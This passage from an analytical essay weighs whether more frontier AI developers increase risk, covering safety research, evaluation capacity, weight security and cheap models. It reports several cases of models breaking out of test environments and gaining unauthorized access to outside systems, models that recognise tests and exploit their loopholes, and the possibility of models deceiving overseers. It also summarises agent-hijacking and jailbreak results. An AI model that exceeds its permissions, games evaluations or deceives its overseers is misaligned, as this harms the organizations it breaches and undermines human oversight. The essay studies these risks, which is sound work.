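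| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | None |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | None |

The top three companies published 114 of the 127 papers, and the bottom five published four. Paper counts are a crude measure, partly because companies publish in different forms. *how much of ai labs research is safety* warns against comparing Google DeepMind's list of papers too directly with the posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. But these differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

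The scores are less reliable, partly because they rest mainly on public information. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so they may do more than the Index shows. One of the Index's 37 indicators is also whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which concerns policy as much as safety practice.

Even so, the weaker developers' main effect has probably been to add lineages that nobody has tested thoroughly. This matters less if their models are months behind the frontier, because the leaders have already tested models with similar capabilities. But tests of rival models are a weaker guide to how a model will behave than to what it can do, since the models in the simulated jobs described earlier behaved so differently from one another.

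### Computing for safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to make the use of computing more visible. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing from 13 to 20 July 2026. That is close to the 5% Gan assumed in the race model, but the estimate covers one company for one week, and what counts as safety work is partly a matter of judgement.

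The same percentage of a research computing budget funds very different amounts of safety research at different companies. If Anthropic had spent 6% of its 2025 research computing budget on safety, it would have spent about $250 million, more than MiniMax spent on all its research computing in nine months of that year. A small developer could therefore spend a larger share on safety than Anthropic and still be unable to afford the same experiments.

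Monitoring is different because the computing it needs depends mainly on how much work the models do. OpenAI has a strong reasoning model review what its internal coding agents do, including their chains of thought. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%. If two developers' models split the work that one developer's models would otherwise do, monitoring them would take about as much computing in total, and only the effort of designing the monitors would double.

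Developers can also move computing to safety from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, shifting computing from customers to safety research does not delay new capabilities. Shifting it from capability research delays them, and the delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models.

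In Gan's baseline, a rule that takes extra computing for safety research from customers, and takes more of it early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, the rule reduces it to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results come from a scenario, but they suggest that a lab could do much more safety research without slowing its progress.

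A lab with close rivals may not want to try this alone, because customers who get slower service can go elsewhere. In Gan's model, a regulator sets the rule, and a rule that applied to every developer would remove most of that worry. The extra computing would also help little without enough researchers, or capable enough AI systems, to design good experiments.

### How much can outside evaluators test?

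The best-known independent evaluators are METR, CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Of the nine models in the table, the UK institute tested two before release and CAISI tested one. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this was because METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. METR therefore had to choose between two projects at the same company, even before any additional developer asked for its time.

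Evaluators often have little time with each model. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was between two and three weeks. A team that spent three weeks on each model could test about 17 models a year. That would be enough for four developers releasing four models each, but a fifth developer would have to wait or do without.

Deeper testing takes more time with each developer. As part of a longer collaboration, OpenAI showed the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the chains of thought of its monitoring models. Anthropic has promised evaluators ongoing access, and they will work inside the company. These arrangements should catch more problems, but an organization that places staff inside one company has fewer to send to another.

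Even the leading companies have important gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine disclosed an independent review of its own safety evaluations. OpenAI said outside tests of its model finished only after many of its staff had begun using it, so those tests could not prevent harm during the first weeks of internal use. None of the companies reported testing its main model in a human uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

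Testing is also becoming harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests. In the simple model above, this raises *F*, so general research could lose people even if the number of lineages stayed the same. Illinois will add to the demand from 2028, when it starts requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

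Having several developers does help evaluators in some ways. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it can reuse its tests and notice when one company's model behaves oddly. An evaluator with several clients also has less to lose by annoying one of them. This matters because the companies pay many of their testers. OpenAI listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it.

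### What rivals contribute

Rival developers try different safety methods, and nobody knows which will work. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei set a goal of developing interpretability tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and turned to more practical uses of what it already understood. OpenAI has put much effort into keeping chains of thought readable so that people can monitor them.

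One of the experts who graded the companies objected that interpretability can find a problem without preventing it, and chain-of-thought monitoring was called untrustworthy in another comment. A single developer that employed all the researchers could still fund several methods, but its managers would have more power to drop one too early.

Researchers who think their employer is careless can also move to a rival or start a new company. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic has since published more safety papers than any other company in the Index. Some of the same people would surely have done safety research at OpenAI, so not all of this work is a gain. Still, Anthropic is a new lineage that produced far more safety research than it needed for its own models.

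Leaving does less good if researchers cannot explain why they left. The Index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company.

Open-weight developers contribute to safety research even if they publish none themselves. Anyone can study the inside of a DeepSeek or Qwen model, and DeepSeek has released versions saved partway through training. University researchers can therefore study these models without a developer's permission, though their findings may not always apply to the strongest closed models.

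Another lineage may become more useful as AI takes over safety work. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, but acknowledges that a capable model might deceive people or conceal evidence. A rival's model could provide a second check on that analysis, as in the payments example.

### Pooling the work

Developers could reduce the number of safety researchers that many lineages require by sharing more of the work. Suppose that 20 of each lineage's 40 researchers design tests, and that all developers could use the same ones. Nine lineages would then need 20 researchers to design the tests and 20 more each to run them, or 200 in all. That is 160 fewer than if every developer worked alone. With four lineages, sharing the tests would reduce the number needed by 60.

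But developers who share tests also share any gaps in them. If the developers of models A and B had used the same tests, B would have been less likely to catch A's mistake. It would be safer for developers to test one another's models with their own methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. This saves less work than sharing tests but keeps the developers' methods different.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several other ways labs could cooperate, including reporting incidents to one another, sharing safety methods, pooling computing for safety tests and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Pooled computing could be especially useful to small developers, which often cannot afford intensive tests.

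Fear of antitrust law may discourage some of this cooperation. US law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and courts judge many other kinds of cooperation by their effect on competition. An agreement to pause is probably the riskiest, because it restricts what the companies produce. Sharing safety methods should be easier to defend, but a detailed account of how a company tests its next model could reveal what that model can do and when it will be ready.

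Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government to explain which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. Felstead suggests that regulators publish such guidance, or that Congress protect safety cooperation through laws like those that already cover joint research and information sharing. An exemption would have to be narrow, since companies could otherwise use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out.

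The law has not prevented all cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that funds independent safety research. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share safety information, though it has published few details.

None of the five lowest-scoring companies in the Index belongs to the forum. Antitrust reform would mainly help companies that already want to cooperate. Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral could already run public tests such as RE-Bench and Cybench without an agreement with any competitor.

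## Does each extra developer make theft or escape of a model more likely?

Each extra developer probably makes theft or escape more likely, but how much depends on how well it guards its models and how close they are to the frontier. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which for a leading closed model is hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

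### One breach is enough

If any stolen frontier model would do the harm, it makes little difference which developer loses one. Suppose each of *N* developers has a probability *q* of a breach over some period, and their breaches are independent. Then

P(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*.

If *q* is 10%, the chance of at least one breach among five developers is 41%, as with the five independent models in the earlier example. To lower that chance to 10%, each developer would have to cut its own probability to about 2%.

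Breaches are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use much of the same software and hardware. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of a breach. This includes a 5% chance that a flaw in a program they all use exposes all five at once, and the rest comes from each developer's own mistakes. The chance of at least one breach is then 27.5%. An extra lineage adds less to this risk because of the overlap, which also makes it a poor backup.

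The formula also assumes that thieves attack every developer. A criminal gang that can afford only one serious attempt will choose the easiest target. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing its weights to such an attempt, the gang's chance of success is 10%, the same as if there were only one developer. But if the fifth developer's chance is 30%, the gang will choose it and succeed 30% of the time, however careful the other four are. A hostile state that attacked all five would have a 54% chance of getting at least one model. States can do this fairly cheaply because, as RAND (2024) points out, they build their hacking tools once and use them many times.

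Anyone can download an open-weight model, and in early 2026 the best of these were only about four months behind the best closed models. A thief would therefore gain little by stealing a closed model that is further behind than that. The newcomer that adds most to the danger is one that reaches the frontier before its security is ready.

### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of a developer's security is the set of five levels (SL1 to SL5) in the same RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on out-of-date software, bribery and armed break-ins. It defines each level by the attackers that level should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

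| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
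| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure because some thought it would also hinder legitimate work.

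They agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This is hard to settle from the record of past attacks because many of the best attacks never become public.

### What developers have reached

Developers say little about their security, so most ratings are outsiders' judgements. Thiergart's May 2025 talk, *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. A year later, Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies broadly at SL3. It also credited Anthropic with some measures close to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data.

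Anthropic's standard for its most powerful models requires protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers state hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, though AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. Some other developers have made no public commitment about security.

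The security of the least-protected developer matters more than the average level. If the five best-guarded developers all reached SL4 and a sixth with an equally capable model stayed at SL2, a criminal syndicate could still steal the sixth developer's model.

### The price of moving up

There are few public estimates of the cost in dollars. RAND concluded that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level, that some measures would take years, and that no one could yet reach SL5.

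The most detailed plan for getting there is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from several frontier developers. It is designed to counter an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in sealed-off computer systems, each inside a single building, and move large amounts of data between buildings only on encrypted physical drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The buildings would need electromagnetic shielding, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

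The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Since the buildings and hardware take years to prepare, a company that reached the frontier in 2028 without planning for SL5 would probably lack adequate protection for several years.

Anthropic has described the work behind a smaller improvement. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If each engineer spent two and a half months on this, it took about 30 years of engineering time. At $350,000 a year per engineer, that is roughly $11 million in pay, a tiny amount for Anthropic. The delay to its products probably cost more.

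A much longer list of improvements is due by July 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much such a network would slow its researchers down.

### Leaks, intrusions and copying

According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The best-known incident of 2026 was less serious because the intruders used a model but are not reported to have taken its weights. In April, a small unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*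 reports that the group also had information from an earlier breach at a supplier, and had used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites.

Each extra developer adds another site to defend, along with contractors, suppliers and outside testers, some of whom may also work for its rivals.

Research secrets are even harder to protect than weights because, as a later RAND study notes, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. A developer some way behind the frontier may have weights that nobody wants but still know methods that would help a thief catch up.

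Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through large-scale distillation like that of which Anthropic accused MiniMax. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods of attack, and the SL5 draft treats a model's outputs as something to protect. A new developer that sells access gives copiers one more model to query, but they can already query the leading ones, so the added danger is probably small unless the newcomer's controls are much weaker.

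### Agents outside their test environments

A model can also cause harm outside its developer's control without anyone stealing it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. They then breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had reached the internet through a test environment run by another organisation. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so Claude had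 not needed to break out. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access.

In these disclosures the models acted on outside systems, which is less serious than a model copying its own weights to a computer that its developer doesn't control. But the disclosures show that different lineages can fail in similar ways within the same few months. They also show a benefit of having rivals. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished, so without that disclosure it might have found its own incidents much later, or never.

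More capable models could also make breaches spread. Anthropic now worries about its own models hacking their way out and about people using AI models to hack their way in. A model that was stolen or escaped from one developer might help someone steal another developer's weights, in which case the developer with the weakest security would directly endanger the others.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said it was still assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the Act covers these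 incidents. If it does not, the threat of a fine will do little to make developers contain models they are still testing.

### One large project or several small ones

If extra developers add to the danger, merging them might reduce it. Hadshar and Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which leans against a merger for other reasons, mainly the concentration of power. They see two security advantages in a single project. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any of the separate projects, and probably help from the government's best security staff.

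But a single project would be a more attractive target. China might take it as a sign that the United States was staking everything on AI, and try harder to steal the weights. It might also start trying sooner, leaving less time to build defences. And a large enough project could have as many ways in as the separate ones combined, because the number of ways in depends partly on the number of employees and buildings.

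Hadshar and Davidson could not say whether having a single project would make theft more or less likely overall. They thought it was more likely to keep weights from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive.

Halving each attack's chance of success roughly makes up for doubling the number of attacks. Suppose thieves make one serious attempt on each of five developers, with a 10% chance of success each time. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%. If a merged project halved the chance per attempt to 5%, five attempts would carry a 23% chance of at least one theft. The merged project would have to attract about ten attempts to be as exposed as the separate developers.

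Readers of the essay challenged the point about size. One argued that, for the same total resources, a single project should give attackers fewer ways to get in, since its staff would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Hadshar replied that a single project might have more resources. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak something, but a government determined to beat China might build a single project with 1,000.

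Hadshar's example is plausible, but the number of employees matters less if few of them can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. If each project gave 30 people access, three projects would have 90 people with access and a single project would have 30, however large its staff. Having fewer people with access would help protect the weights, but not the research secrets that hundreds of employees need for their work.

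The same reader doubted that earlier attacks would do much harm, because the stolen models would be weaker. Hadshar partly agreed but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous.

### Could a government protect several developers?

Another reader objected that several projects could never be nearly as secure as one, because overall security would only be as good as the weakest project's. Hadshar answered that each project only had to be secure enough for the risk, even if a single project would be more secure. She expected the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects.

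Her answer seems right in principle. If better security cut each developer's chance of a breach from 10% to 1%, five developers would have a 4.9% chance of at least one breach, about half the chance for a single developer still at 10%. Raising every developer's security could therefore reduce the risk more than merging the developers would. But a single project that also reached 1% would still be safer than the five, and the standard for "secure enough" rises as the harm from one stolen model grows.

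It is less clear whether the government could do it for five. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for AI companies, where many technical staff are not US citizens. People who have defended against state hackers are also scarce, and every project needs some of its own. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledged that they were not security experts, and the estimate of two to five is one person's judgement.

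The government would also have to be willing to compel the companies to improve their security. Attack Surface AI reviewed that security in 2026 and found no sign that the government would do so.

### Which costs can developers share?

Each developer needs much of the same security work, including vetting staff, monitoring networks, responding to intrusions and repeatedly testing defenses by trying to break in. Security measures also make its researchers' work slower and more awkward.

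The cost of securing buildings depends more on the number of sites than on the number of developers. The SL5 draft requires every facility on the protected network to meet the full standard, so a company with ten data centres on that network would have to harden all ten. Two developers renting space in the same hardened data centre could share some of that cost, but a physical break-in might then expose both.

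Designing the defences is much easier to share:

- Developers can all work from the same standard. Besides the SL5 draft, *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary US standards for frontier developers, introduced in three phases.
- A chipmaker can build protection into a processor once and sell it to everyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that could keep weights safe even from some of the most capable attackers.
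- Attack Surface AI suggests that companies release tools for checking suppliers' software and investigating attacks.
- After its incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers of its least restricted models to follow certain rules, such as cutting off internet access by default and monitoring every run as it happens. Other developers could ask for the same.

Sharing defences helps small developers most, because they can least afford to design their own. It should also bring the developers with the weakest defences closer to the level of the rest, and improvements at those developers do the most good.

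But a flaw in a shared tool exposes everyone who relies on it, and states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software. The SL5 draft uses design diversity to reduce this risk in one case, data travelling between sites. The data must pass in turn through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a thief who can defeat one still has to defeat the other.

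## Do crowded markets lead users to weaker or less-tested models?

More lineages give deployers more models to choose from, and some of the cheaper ones are weaker or less tested than the leading models. Many companies choose them, often for good reasons. A weaker model adds little risk if its mistakes are easy to notice and correct, but more if buyers cannot see its flaws or if other people suffer the consequences.

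### What buyers can judge

A deployer usually compares models on price, performance, control over its data and how easily it could switch to another model later. It can judge these fairly well. Developers publish their prices, and the deployer can try each model on its own work. If it wants to keep its data on its own servers, it can download an open-weight model.

Safety is much harder to judge than performance. Suppose a company tries two models on 200 tasks each. If one succeeds on 85% of them and the other on 65%, the company will almost certainly notice. But if a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, there is only a 2% chance that the mistake will turn up in the trial. The company also won't learn how the model responds to attackers unless it pays somebody to attack the model.

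Published scores can mislead buyers even about performance. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two programming tests. DeepSeek's model scored 74% and OpenAI's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different language. DeepSeek's own results, from benchmarks it had selected, suggested its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found a much larger gap.

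The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models 8–10 months behind closed ones on private tests, but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, is therefore at the low end. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a somewhat longer lag in hacking ability than Epoch AI's overall figure. The British government's AI Security Institute put the hacking lag at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten in 2025.

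A company that chooses the best open-weight model is using one roughly half a year behind the leading models. That lag matters little for work the leading models could already do well half a year ago.

### Safety work that nobody pays for

If buyers cannot judge safety, developers may have too little reason to provide it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a simpler case, in which buyers can see how much safety work a developer has done. One developer sells several competing companies access to its model. These could be travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the companies money. Both the developer and the companies can pay for safety training to make accidents rarer.

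Let *x* be the total safety training an agency's model receives from the developer and the agency. In Tsoy's model, the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to a power of *x*. Suppose accidents cost an agency $1 million divided by *x*, and each unit of training costs $10,000. If the agency supplies all the training itself, its total cost is lowest at *x* = 10, where accidents and training cost $100,000 each. If the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 4 units, the agency adds 6, and if the developer has supplied 12, the agency adds none.

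Competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, since each wants an advantage over the others. But the developer may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $200,000 of safety work would save ten agencies $50,000 each. If the developer could recover 30% of that $500,000 through higher fees, it would earn $150,000, which is less than the work costs, so it wouldn't do it.

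An agency that uses an open-weight model with hardly any safety training has to provide nearly all of that training itself, and would stop at 10 units. Its accidents would then cost $100,000, compared with about $83,000 if it used a closed model whose developer had supplied 12 units.

Developers have less reason to spend on safety when buyers cannot see the work. Suppose a developer with 1,000 customers could spend $5 million on tests that would save each customer $20,000. It would have to charge each customer $5,000 more, which well-informed customers would gladly pay. Customers who cannot tell good tests from bad ones will go to a rival that skips the tests and charges $5,000 less. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the slang for a used car with hidden faults. An established developer can partly overcome it with a good reputation, which a newcomer lacks.

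Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents and leaves out catastrophes, which developers probably have even less commercial reason to prevent.

### Chinese models in American companies

The best-documented case of companies choosing cheaper models comes from a report that the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees had spent seven months studying why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

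Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Each day, one helps with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

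Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists low cost, easy customisation and good performance as the companies' reasons for using Chinese models. Airbnb's arrangement also keeps its customers' data in the United States, which largely addresses a common worry about Chinese technology.

The chairmen were making a political case. They announced their findings under the heading "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). When they opened the investigation in April, they had already said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened critical infrastructure. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper which has its own interest in the matter, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

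The facts about the three companies come from the companies' own records and answers, so they are more reliable than the chairmen's conclusions. But three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" and do not appear to accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

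A more neutral source also suggests that adoption is substantial. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 400 models from many developers, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to try different models. Its figures also leave out companies that run models on their own servers, as Airbnb does, and those that buy access directly from a developer.

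### Hijacked and jailbroken

Using a cheaper model is a safety problem only if the model is less safe for the work it does. The clearest comparison is from September 2025, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and two kinds of attack.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

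The second attack, jailbreaking, uses a specially worded request to get around a model's refusals. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The difference in hijacking could matter a good deal to a large company. If a service handles 80,000 exchanges a day and one in 10,000 contains a hijacking attempt, an agent that follows the instructions in 1% of those attempts would be hijacked about once every 12 days. An agent 12 times more likely to follow them would be hijacked nearly every day.

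The size of that danger depends on the assumed 1%. CAISI's summary gives the ratio between the models but not how often either was hijacked. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results do not include any filters a company might add around the model. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". The numbers are still useful, but they describe models that are more than a year old.

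Later tests were less complete. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost, and its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and downloads. Neither reported hijacking results. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

The same month, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to break into computer systems, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cannot show whether American models would have refused, because the testers had turned off those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. Kimi was also much less capable, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for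 the strongest American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has drawn the most criticism. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks. But Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for OpenAI and Meta, also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

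Buyers have a good reason to avoid a model that attackers can easily hijack, because their own data and customers are at risk. They have much less reason to avoid one that criminals can easily jailbreak, because the victims are other people. DoorDash, for example, does not use its models to write malware, so it loses nothing if they would write it for someone else. Customers are therefore unlikely to pay for resistance to jailbreaking, even though the public needs it. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

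### What developers publish at release

OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a long safety report, known as a system card, when they release a major model. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A technical report may describe a model's design and scores without covering how the model behaves under attack, so a buyer can't assume it is equivalent to a system card.

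Z.ai took more care than usual with GLM-5.3. It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and can keep that control for as long as they sell the models. Z.ai lost control when it released the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. The House chairmen estimate that doing so takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

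Even a thorough safety report is of limited use to most buyers, because the developer chooses what to test and few buyers employ anyone who could identify the missing tests. Independent tests are easier to compare, but the *AI Safety Index* listed no independent pre-release tests for its five lowest-scoring developers.

### Ergo at a tenth of the price

A weaker model can be good value if it costs much less, as with Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

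Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents. If the user can tell at once that a program does not work, the best plan is to try Ergo first and give its failures to Opus. On 100 tasks, Ergo costs $10 and fails 35 times, and Opus then costs $35, for a total of $45, compared with $100 for Opus alone. The combination should also succeed at least as often as Opus alone, which fails 15 of the 100, because a task fails only if both models fail it. If the two models' failures were independent, about 95 tasks would succeed.

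The comparison changes if nobody notices the failures until they have done some damage. Each model's total cost for 100 tasks then depends on how much each failure costs:

| Loss from each failure | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $45 | $115 |
| $4.50 | $167.50 | $167.50 |
| $20 | $710 | $400 |

Ergo is cheaper only if a failure costs less than $4.50, which is four and a half times the price of using Opus. At $60 an hour, that covers less than five minutes of a programmer's time. Opus is therefore often cheaper overall for professional programming, unless automatic tests catch most of the failures. If tests caught four-fifths of them, 7 of Ergo's 100 programs would still contain an unnoticed error, compared with 3 of Opus's.

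Cheap models are best suited to high-volume routine work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Summarizing support calls is a good example, if staff can go back to the original call. A cheap model is a poor choice for an agent that reads messages from strangers and can also issue refunds or open customer records, especially if the model is easier to hijack.

A company may also save money at other people's expense. If each failure costs $10 but the company bears only $3 of that, it will choose Ergo, even though Opus would be better once the customers' losses are included.

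None of this requires an additional lineage, because the leading developers also sell cheap, weak models. When CAISI looked for an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro on price, it chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall capability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In the 2025 comparison, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

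Extra lineages therefore need not make the models people use weaker. They add risk mainly when their developers test and protect a cheap model less well than a leading developer would. Companies that want open weights have fewer options, and the House chairmen concede that American developers had not offered an open-weight model with a competitive combination of price and performance. Amazon's Ergo model, released 11 days after the report, is an attempt to provide one. If the Chinese models disappeared, some of their users would pay more for a better-tested model, and others would do without AI or keep using an old copy that nobody was updating.

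### The price of a second supplier

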